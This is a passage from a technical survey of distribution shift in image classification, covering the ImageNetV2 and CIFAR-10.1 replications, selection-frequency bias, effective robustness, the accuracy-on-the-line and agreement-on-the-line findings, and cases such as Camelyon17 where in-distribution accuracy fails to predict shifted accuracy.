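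The models in the table come close to this pattern. After conversion, the CIFAR-10 models fall by 0.44 to 0.50, although their drops in percentage points differ fivefold. The ImageNet models fall by 0.31 to 0.36, with AlexNet falling least and PNASNet most. Steep slopes would be expected if the new images were slightly harder for all the models, so they are weak evidence that the better models withstand the shift better.

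### How image selection changes the score

Recht and colleagues built two more versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of Flickr photographs. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (the standard ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
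| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Images that nearly every worker accepts tend to be easier for classifiers too, so models score even higher on a test set made only of such images than on the original. Accuracy differs by about 14 points across the three versions, roughly the full range among the study's convolutional networks that outperformed AlexNet. Selection frequency doesn't explain what makes an image hard, but Recht and colleagues suggested object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes.

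They also tested other explanations for the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, but this accounted for at most one percentage point of the drop. Retuning one network's settings for the new test set raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Torralba and Efros's classifier, by contrast, had easily told datasets apart. But the network had only 3,200 training images, so it may have missed subtle differences.

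The ImageNet result remained puzzling because workers had selected the images in the standard ImageNetV2 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the original validation images. By this measure, the new images should not have been harder.

### The bias in matching selection frequencies

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the accuracy drop to the matching step. Ten workers' selections give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select an image, and matching on these estimates can bias the resulting set even when their errors are unbiased.

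Engstrom and colleagues explain this with coins. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads all ten times as matches for the rigged ones. About one fair coin in a thousand will qualify. These coins have the same ten results as the rigged ones, but in further flips they will land heads only half the time.

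The original validation images had already passed a filter that removed images workers seldom selected, while the new candidates from Flickr had not. If an image from each group has a measured selection frequency of 0.75, the Flickr image's score is more likely to be inflated by chance, so its true selection frequency is probably lower.

In a simplified version, Engstrom and colleagues assumed that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. With n workers per image, the matched set then has the distribution

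n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, about 29% of the matched set is distributed like the unfiltered candidates. Forty workers would reduce this share to 9%, but no finite number would eliminate it.

They then had 40 workers judge every ImageNetV2 image and a sample of the original images, mixed together. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder after all. Both figures are higher than Recht and colleagues found, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and screened the workers. To check that their new setup had not caused the difference, they also reanalysed the 2019 data. When they matched images using five workers' judgements instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, which fits their explanation.

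Finally, they estimated what the models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones:

| Method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the images by their new selection frequencies | 5.7 points |
| Also estimate the leftover bias by leaving out one worker at a time (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

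The lowest figure depends on the form of the statistical model, but simple reweighting removes half the gap. The 2019 data contained too few judgements for Engstrom and colleagues to repeat the full correction on them. They also named two uncorrected sources of bias that might explain some of the remaining gap. The first is that some workers are stricter than others. The second is that workers from two periods had approved the original images, while only the later group had approved the new ones.

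Under the correction, harder images account for about eight points of the drop, but the models still do worse on those images.

### People on the same images

If the new images are harder, people might also do worse on them. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the images that were hardest for models in the original and new CIFAR-10 test sets. On average, the students did 0.8 points better on the new images. The researchers regarded this result as preliminary.

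Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although a picture of a desk may also show a laptop and a mouse. Three of the researchers therefore reviewed 182,597 predictions by 72 models on about 40,000 images and marked each prediction right or wrong. Multi-label accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches any of the image's valid labels.

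Five of the researchers then trained themselves on the 1,000 classes, using original validation images that were not in the test. They labelled 1,000 images from each test set, shuffled together, and could consult a written guide and 100 training images per class. The median labeller spent 36 hours on the task.

| Labeller or model | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
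| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, pretrained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Each person's scores on the original and new images were within one point of each other, while the models in the study dropped by 5 to 8 points. High human accuracy alone does not explain the difference, because Person A did worse than FixRes on the original images but better on the new ones. Persons A, B and C had seen the images and their labels months earlier, but D and E had not, and all five had similar results. With 1,000 images per set, each person's change is uncertain by about two points, so human accuracy may have dropped slightly.

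These results are compatible with those of Engstrom and colleagues. Selection frequency reflects quick judgements by workers paid a few cents per grid, whereas the five labellers had trained for the task and could take as long as they liked. A careful labeller may correctly classify an image that misleads a hurried worker. The labellers' results show that a classifier could in principle do equally well on both sets.

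FixRes is an early test of whether more data helps. Its pretraining set was about a thousand times the size of ImageNet, but its accuracy still fell 5.9 points on the rebuilt test set. That drop was smaller than ResNet-50's in percentage points, but no smaller on the probit scale.

### Later models and images with several labels

The drop persists in later models. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models, including recent transformers and some that had learned from CLIP's representations. All were less accurate on ImageNetV2, with top-1 accuracy falling by roughly 6 to 14 points.

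Anzaku and colleagues argue that most of this drop is an artefact of counting only one label per image as correct. For the original images, they used the labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), for which human raters reassessed the validation set. For ImageNetV2, they used the labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). About 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one label, compared with about 16% of the original images. When any valid label counted as correct, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. On a stricter measure, which checks whether a model's top answers include all the valid labels, the drops were 0 to 6 points.

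These smaller drops probably make the models look better than they are. Different teams labelled the two sets by different procedures, and each extra label gives a model another answer that counts as correct. Shankar and colleagues, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, estimate that 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones have several valid labels, a much smaller difference. When Shankar and colleagues labelled both sets by the same procedure, the models' accuracy still dropped by 5 to 8 points. Scoring against single labels therefore seems to account for some of the drop, but not all of it.

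Large-scale pretraining also wasn't necessary for a small gap. The only four models that lost less than one point on the stricter measure all belong to the VOLO family, which was trained on ImageNet alone but with additional labels for parts of each image.

### Whether models had overfitted the test set

Prediction 1 does not explain the progress on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, because newer models kept their lead on images that nobody could have tuned them to. After Engstrom and colleagues' correction, the slope for ImageNet is 1.01 ± 0.09. The argument based on slopes greater than 1 therefore no longer holds, but a slope near 1 still means that gains on the old test set carry over almost fully to the new one.

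Recht and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison would miss overfitting that caused the same accuracy drop, in points, for every model. On ImageNet, the corrected gap of 3.6 points includes the effects of any overfitting and of every other difference between the two test sets. Overfitting therefore probably accounts for no more than a few points, unless the new images are easier in some unmeasured way.

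Recht and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to check more directly whether developers had overfitted the old test images. They retrained three networks five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the original training images and adding the old test images to the training set. One network, which had scored 93.6% on the old test set, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images but only 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. If developers had overfitted the old test images in particular, accuracy on the held-out images should have been lower than on the old test set. The check is imperfect because developers had worked with the training images too.

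It is less clear why so much reuse of the test sets led to so little overfitting. Recht and colleagues suggested that the models researchers compare may be too similar for tuning to exploit chance features of a test set. They also suggested that the way researchers build on published results may limit how much information about the test images leaks into new models.

### What a near-replica can show about larger shifts

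ImageNetV2 mainly tests models on somewhat harder photographs of the same kind. The results support prediction 2 in one respect, since accuracy fell by many points even though the source of the images hardly changed. But a model can fail because an image is hard or because it is unlike anything in the training data, and ImageNetV2 images are much more often hard than unfamiliar. Its results therefore cannot show how far accuracy would fall on sketches or unusual viewpoints.

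The stable ranking may not extend to such images either. Recht and colleagues' illustration uses one number for each model's skill and one for each image's difficulty. This is plausible when both test sets contain ordinary Flickr photographs, but a model trained on many drawings could be much better than other models on sketches and no better on photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether rankings hold under larger shifts, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions.

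## Accuracy on the line and effective robustness across many models

Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 against its accuracy on the original ImageNet images, and the points lay close to a straight line. Taori and colleagues found similar lines for other natural shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to other datasets and gave it its name.

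### Why the accuracies need rescaling

A straight line is poorly suited to raw percentages because accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%. The line Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 percentages predicts negative accuracy on the new test set for any model that scores below 43% on the original. A percentage point also represents more progress at the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them.

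Researchers therefore transform both axes before fitting the line. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the accuracy as a fraction. Miller and colleagues used the probit, Φ⁻¹(a), which Recht and colleagues had also tried. Both transforms map the range from 0 to 1 onto an unbounded scale, and the points lie much closer to a line with either one.

### Effective and relative robustness

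Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem of comparing models with two hypothetical ones. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points to the first model's five. To separate the effect of a shift from general accuracy, they defined the effective robustness of a model f as

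ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

Here acc_ID and acc_shift are the accuracies on the two test sets, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model that scores x in-distribution. To find β, a line is fitted to the logit-transformed accuracies of standard models only, meaning those trained on the usual ImageNet images without any technique meant to increase robustness. The line's predictions are then converted back to percentages. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

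They paired this with relative robustness, τ, which is the change in shifted accuracy when someone applies a technique to an existing model f and obtains a new model f′:

τ(f′) = acc_shift(f′) − acc_shift(f).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fitted line is logit(acc_shift) = 0.9 · logit(acc_ID) − 0.6. A model that scores 80% in-distribution has a logit of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The line gives 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.6 = 0.648, which converts to a predicted accuracy of 65.6% on the shifted images. If the model scores 70% on them, its effective robustness is 4.4 points.

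| Invented model | In-distribution | Shifted | Predicted by the line | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 84.0% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0 | – |
| Same network after robustness training | 80.0% | 70.0% | 65.6% | +4.4 | −0.9 |
| Larger ordinary network | 88.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0 | +5.8 |
| Original network, guessing at random half the time | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.1% | +6.4 | −35.4 |

The larger ordinary network is the better choice for the shifted images, although its effective robustness is zero. The last row adapts an example from Miller and colleagues. Replacing half of a model's predictions with random guesses among 1,000 classes roughly halves both accuracies and the gap between them, so a much worse model ends up above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore required a useful technique to score above zero on both measures.

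### Robustness methods on 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 existing models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used some technique to increase robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set.

Four of the natural shifts were dataset shifts, in which the test images come from a different collection: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and two sets of single video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Where a test set covered only some of ImageNet's classes, as ObjectNet does, in-distribution accuracy was also measured on those classes alone. The lines fitted to the standard models had r² values of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust. The YTBB-Robust fit may be looser because its classes match ImageNet's poorly and the test set is small.

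On these four shifts, most robustness techniques left models on or very near the line. These techniques included altering the training images, changing the network's architecture, and adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it.

Adversarial training did improve effective robustness to another kind of shift. Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring video frames that look almost identical to people, and counted a model as correct on a group only if it classified every frame correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. But for versions of ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary training gave higher accuracy on the shifted frames. These models resemble the second row of the invented example.

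Results were better on ImageNet-R, the test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a randomly altered neural network, reached 11.2 points of effective robustness when combined with another augmentation method. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and also gained 5.7 points of relative robustness. So the general finding that robustness techniques did not help applies much more to photographs than to renditions.

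### Why gains on synthetic shifts did not carry over

Several of the models with robustness techniques did much better than expected on synthetic shifts, but robustness to synthetic shifts was related only weakly, if at all, to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a natural shift. Across the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

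Earlier studies probably found stronger correlations because they did not control for standard accuracy. A more accurate model tends to do better on both corrupted images and natural shifts, so the two scores rise together even if robustness to corruptions does nothing to improve performance on natural shifts. One earlier study reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and consistency across video frames. When Taori and colleagues adjusted for standard accuracy, they found mostly far lower correlations between performance on corruptions and on their video tests, although the two studies also prepared their videos differently.

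Training on a corruption also tends to make a network robust to that corruption and little else. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1% of its accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. On the video test, it lost 18% and the ordinary network 19%. Natural shifts can change objects, composition and lighting together, and a filter applied to existing photographs reproduces few of these changes. Taori and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their result concerns the corruptions and techniques available in 2020.

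Robustness to brightness changes and some kinds of blur predicted robustness to dataset shifts better than robustness to other corruptions did. However, models trained on those corruptions did not become substantially more robust to the dataset shifts.

### Models trained on more data

The most consistent exceptions on the dataset shifts were models that had learned from larger and more varied collections. Even these results were mixed, as the figures for ImageNetV2 show:

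| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard ImageNet | 76.1% | −0.77 points |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.09 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | A billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 85.1% | +1.54 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | ImageNet and 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | 88.3% | +1.11 points |
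| ResNet-101 | The same JFT collection | 79.2% | −0.23 points |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | The full ImageNet collection, then standard ImageNet | 84.8% | −1.35 points |

EfficientNet-L2 was the most accurate of these models on ImageNet. It lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while the line predicts a loss of 8.6 points for a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Several hundred times as much data had therefore closed about an eighth of the gap. The positive values in the table are also not much larger than the scatter among ordinary ImageNet models, since ResNet-50 lies 0.77 points below the line and GoogLeNet lies about one point above it.

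The effect was far larger on ImageNet-R, where effective robustness reached 29.1 points for a model trained on extra data. Taori and colleagues warned that the Instagram and JFT datasets might contain many renditions, which ImageNet mostly lacks. They asked the makers of the Instagram dataset about this but had no figures when they published. The 29.1 points may therefore come more from training on similar pictures than from an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

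To isolate the effect of dataset size, researchers trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell on both the original and the new test images, but effective robustness did not change. The researchers noted that they had tested only datasets smaller than ImageNet, so they could not rule out that larger ones would improve effective robustness.

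### The same pattern on other datasets

Earlier theory gave little reason to expect such regular results. The standard theorems limit the gap between a model's accuracy on the original images and on the shifted images by a measure of how much the two image distributions differ. If they differ a lot, the theorems allow almost any accuracy on the shifted images. In the ImageNet results, the shifted accuracy was clearly lower than the original accuracy but still highly predictable from it.

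Miller and colleagues tested how far this regularity extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. These included modern networks and older methods such as logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. The table lists some of their comparisons. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy, measured on the probit scale, that the line accounts for.

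| Training dataset | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second repetition of the original collection procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images of the same classes taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region of the world | 162 | 0.984 |
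| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | New lighting and textures; the task is to estimate the object's pose | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, photos from wildlife cameras | Cameras in new locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | The same cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Some of the high values reflect the wide range of model accuracies, since a point or two of scatter is small compared with a spread of tens of points. But for CIFAR-10.1 and similar shifts, Miller and colleagues conjectured that the line predicts the accuracy of any conventionally trained model to within one percentage point. The loose fit in the last row is one of several exceptions.

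They then varied one aspect of training at a time on CIFAR-10: model size, the settings of the training algorithm, the number of passes through the training data, and the amount of data, using random samples of between 1% and 80% of the images. Each change moved models along the line, but R² stayed at 0.99. A half-trained deep network and a fully trained simpler model with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy were about equally accurate on CIFAR-10.2.

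Later work found a similar role for model size. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images that change gradually, larger models lost less accuracy under the shifts, but their higher in-distribution accuracy explained the advantage. In one family of transformers, larger models did slightly worse on the shifted images than their in-distribution accuracy would predict. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in language models, whose losses on different datasets follow trends that depend on the pretraining data and only weakly on size or architecture.

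Pretraining on different data sometimes moved models off the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 but stayed on the same line, and the same happened with the satellite images. On the wildlife photos, pretrained models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints could help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

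They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning, restricting the answers to the matching classes. These networks fell off the usual line because their accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 were closer to equal. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, which favours the CIFAR-10 test set. The networks still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2, so its images are probably also harder for current methods. Two CLIP models tested in the same way were only slightly above the usual line.

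### Why the points might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offered a simplified mathematical model of such a shift. There are two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each image is a list of d numbers, x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and the same variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. If θ is the list of weights and ‖θ‖ its length, the classifier's accuracy is

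acc_ID = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

so its probit accuracy is the expression in brackets, which measures how well θ is aligned with the difference between the classes.

The shift replaces μ with aμ + bΔ and σ with cσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1 and a, b and c are fixed positive numbers. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_shift) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (b/(cσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between θ and a random direction. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this factor is roughly 1/√d in size and the second term almost disappears. This leaves a line with slope a/c, which is the same for every linear classifier, whatever algorithm or amount of data produced it. With a = 0.7 and c = 1, the values in one of the paper's simulations, a classifier that scores 95% in-distribution scores about 87.5%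 after the shift.

This model explains why the probit scale works and why ordinary changes to training move a classifier only along the line. It also suggests how a classifier could leave the line. Pretraining data may contain information about Δ, and θ and Δ would then be related. An adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to do the most damage. The linear relationship also fails if the shift changes the pattern of variation in the images and not just its overall amount.

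Miller and colleagues tested the last case by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, the line fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.44. Noise with the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images raised R² to 0.93, as the model predicts.

Real images, however, are far from normally distributed. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in the simulation. The predicted line has no offset, so a classifier with 50% accuracy would stay at 50%, but the lines fitted to real test sets usually have one. Miller and colleagues presented the model as a starting point for theory.

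Mania and Sra (2020) offer a different explanation in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, based on how similar models' mistakes are. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of the images, and in 76% of the pairs this happened on less than 5%. Better models mostly get the same images right as weaker ones, plus some more.

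Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. The middle model can end up far from the line between the other two only if the shift greatly changes how many images only the two better models get right, relative to how many only the best one gets right. Mania and Sra measured how much such shares differ between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and proved that a shift of that size could put the middle model at most 5.5 points off the line. If the models' errors were independent, it could be more than 16 points off. Real models lie much closer to the line than 5.5 points, so the argument explains the general pattern but not how closely models follow it. It also implies that, under a moderate shift, a model well above the line must get many images right that otherwise stronger models get wrong.

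### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer who knows the line for a shift can estimate a new model's accuracy on the shifted images from its in-distribution accuracy. But fitting the line normally requires labels for the shifted images, which can be expensive. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate the line for neural networks without those labels. It uses agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, whether or not it is right. Agreement between pairs of networks fell on a line when accuracy did, and not otherwise. The two lines usually had nearly the same slope and offset.

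Their simpler method has three steps:

1. Run a collection of networks on labelled in-distribution images and unlabelled shifted ones.
2. Compute the agreement of every pair on both sets, and fit a line to the probit values.
3. Apply that line to each network's in-distribution accuracy.

A second version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the shifted images, and solves for all the networks' accuracies together. It needs at least three networks. Its errors are in the last column below.

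| Shifted test set | Accuracy line: slope, offset | Agreement line: slope, offset | R² for accuracy | Average error of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.999 | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.999 | 3.9 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.997 | 2.1 points |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.998 | 1.3 points |
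| Camelyon17-WILDS (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.263 | 5.5 points |

For a network that scores 80% on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts 70.7% on ImageNetV2, while the true accuracy line gives 68.7%. Small differences between the lines therefore affect the prediction, and on CIFAR-10.2 the slopes differ enough to cause a sizeable error even though the fit is almost perfect. A competing method based on the networks' own confidence did better on ImageNetV2, with an average error of 1.1 points, but much worse on the hospital images, with an average error of 11.9 points.

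The main practical advantage is that developers can check whether agreement is on a line before using the estimate. The check relies on observed regularities that no theorem guarantees. The slopes and offsets matched only for neural networks. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also notes that neither accuracy nor agreement is on a line under every kind of shift. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

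### Progress that transfers and a gap that remains

The results on ImageNetV2 had already shown that progress on ImageNet carries over to new photographs of the same kind. On other shifts where accuracy on the original and shifted test sets closely follows a line, the models that did best on the original test set also did best on images from different sources. Developers who improved ImageNet accuracy also improved ObjectNet accuracy.

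But the same lines support the prediction that accuracy falls outside the dataset. On the CIFAR-10.2 line in the table above, a network that scores 95% on the original test set scores about 84% on the new one. It would need about 99.4% on the original set to reach 95% on the new one. A decade of better architectures and training methods had moved models along such lines but had not brought them much closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real data would probably require new algorithmic ideas, since most of the gap remained even with a thousand times as much training data.

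The results also suggest that effective robustness depends more on the source of the training data than on the amount. Adding images from the same source moved models along the line, and only data from other sources moved some of them off it. This fits the critics' complaint about narrow datasets better than a claim that neural networks inherently cannot generalize, but by 2020 the gains on photographs were too small and uneven to settle the question.

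Models with different training data are also difficult to compare because they have no common in-distribution test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large collection of Flickr images. The conclusion about which models were more robust reversed when in-distribution accuracy was measured on YFCC instead of ImageNet. When effective robustness is calculated from ImageNet accuracy alone, a model can therefore look robust partly because it was not trained on ImageNet. The paper proposes predicting accuracy under distribution shift from both in-distribution accuracies together.

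## Where in-distribution accuracy does not predict out-of-distribution accuracy

On some shifts, models with the same in-distribution accuracy differ by tens of percentage points in accuracy on the shifted images. On a few, models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on the shifted images. These exceptions are relevant to the critics' predictions because a model that relies on the background or another incidental cue should fail when that cue stops working, even if it does well on familiar images.

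### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset of small patches cut from images of lymph-node tissue, which models classify by whether they contain tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images, and the hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new one.

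Miller and colleagues varied the training to look for the cause, and also averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs to reduce the effect of chance:

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped when accuracy on held-out in-distribution images peaked | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped when accuracy on a separate set of shifted images peaked | – | 0.46 |
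| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes that imitate differences between hospitals | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging made no difference under standard training, so random variation between runs does not explain the scatter. The colour changes improved the fit and raised average accuracy at the new hospital, which suggests many of the models had relied on colours specific to the training hospitals. But these models all had fairly high in-distribution accuracy, so the tight fit might not extend to less accurate ones. Pretraining on ImageNet, a much more varied dataset, did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable.

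The test set may add to the scatter. All its patches come from ten slides, and patches from one slide look alike, so it is far less varied than a set of that many unrelated patches. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10's airplanes and cats by filling a 10,000-image test set with altered copies of a smaller number of originals. R² was 0.66 with very few originals and 0.94 with hundreds per class. Repetition in the training set lowered R² much less.

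The way researchers measure in-distribution accuracy can also hide its relationship to out-of-distribution accuracy. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and an early version of iWildCam-WILDS assigned photos to the training and in-distribution test sets at random. Some test photos were therefore nearly identical to training photos. Pretrained models all scored well on this test set, but their accuracy at new camera locations varied widely. A later version separated the photos by date, and the relationship became much clearer.

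### Why added noise breaks the line

Some corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, also break the pattern, notably noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Miller and colleagues' model of two normally distributed classes suggests why. Suppose that the features of an image vary by different amounts, and let Σ be the matrix that records how much they vary, separately and together. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the probit accuracy

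Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ).

Adding independent noise of variance s² to every feature changes this to

Φ⁻¹(acc_shift) = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²).

The ratio between in-distribution and out-of-distribution probit accuracy depends on the classifier's weights, θ, unless all the features vary equally and independently, so different classifiers' results no longer fall on one line. Suppose one classifier uses a feature that averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its probit accuracy is 1/0.5 = 2, which corresponds to 97.7% accuracy. A second classifier uses a feature with averages of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and its accuracy is 99.4%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 92.1% and the second's to 65.4%.

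In Miller and colleagues' simulation of this kind of shift, linear classifiers trained with a stronger penalty on large weights performed best. Real networks are more complicated. Under most corruptions, the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy stayed closer to linear on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and they could not explain the difference.

### How the choice of models can hide a trade-off

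*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier empirical studies, by Wenzel and colleagues and by Teney and colleagues, which suggested that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are positively correlated for most datasets and training setups but not all. It also cites work that found a curved rather than linear relationship under subpopulation shift, where the same groups appear in different proportions.

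Teney and colleagues reported that the correlation is sometimes negative on real-world datasets. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they chose to compare. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone trains a small and a large network in three ways each, and the three ways differ in how much the network ends up relying on stain colour:

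| Reliance on colour | Small network: in-distribution, shifted | Large network: in-distribution, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84%, 78% | 92%, 86% |
| Medium | 86%, 74% | 94%, 82% |
| High | 88%, 70% | 96%, 78% |

For either network, accuracy on the shifted images falls four points for every two points gained in-distribution. A researcher who compares only the version of each network with the best in-distribution accuracy will see the opposite trend, because one scores 88% in-distribution and 70% on the shifted images, while the other scores 96% and 78%. This comparison leaves out the best model for the new hospital, which reaches 86% on the shifted images.

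Researchers commonly keep the version of a network with the best in-distribution accuracy. This is similar to the second row of the Camelyon17 table, where stopping training at peak in-distribution accuracy nearly doubled R². The strength of the correlation can therefore depend on which versions the researcher keeps, though this result doesn't prove that there was a trade-off among the discarded versions.

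### Label noise and nuisance features

Sanyal and colleagues asked what could turn the correlation negative. They divide an image's features into signal features, which determine its class, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. Some training labels are wrong. The signal features of a mislabelled image point to its true class, so they cannot account for its label.
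2. A model trained until it fits every label must therefore memorize the mislabelled images by giving weight to nuisance features.
3. On new images from the same source, these weights do little harm. More data also helps the model learn the signal, so in-distribution accuracy rises.
4. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset contains more of them, and the model gives weight to more nuisance features.
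5. A shift that moves many nuisance features at once can then outweigh the signal.

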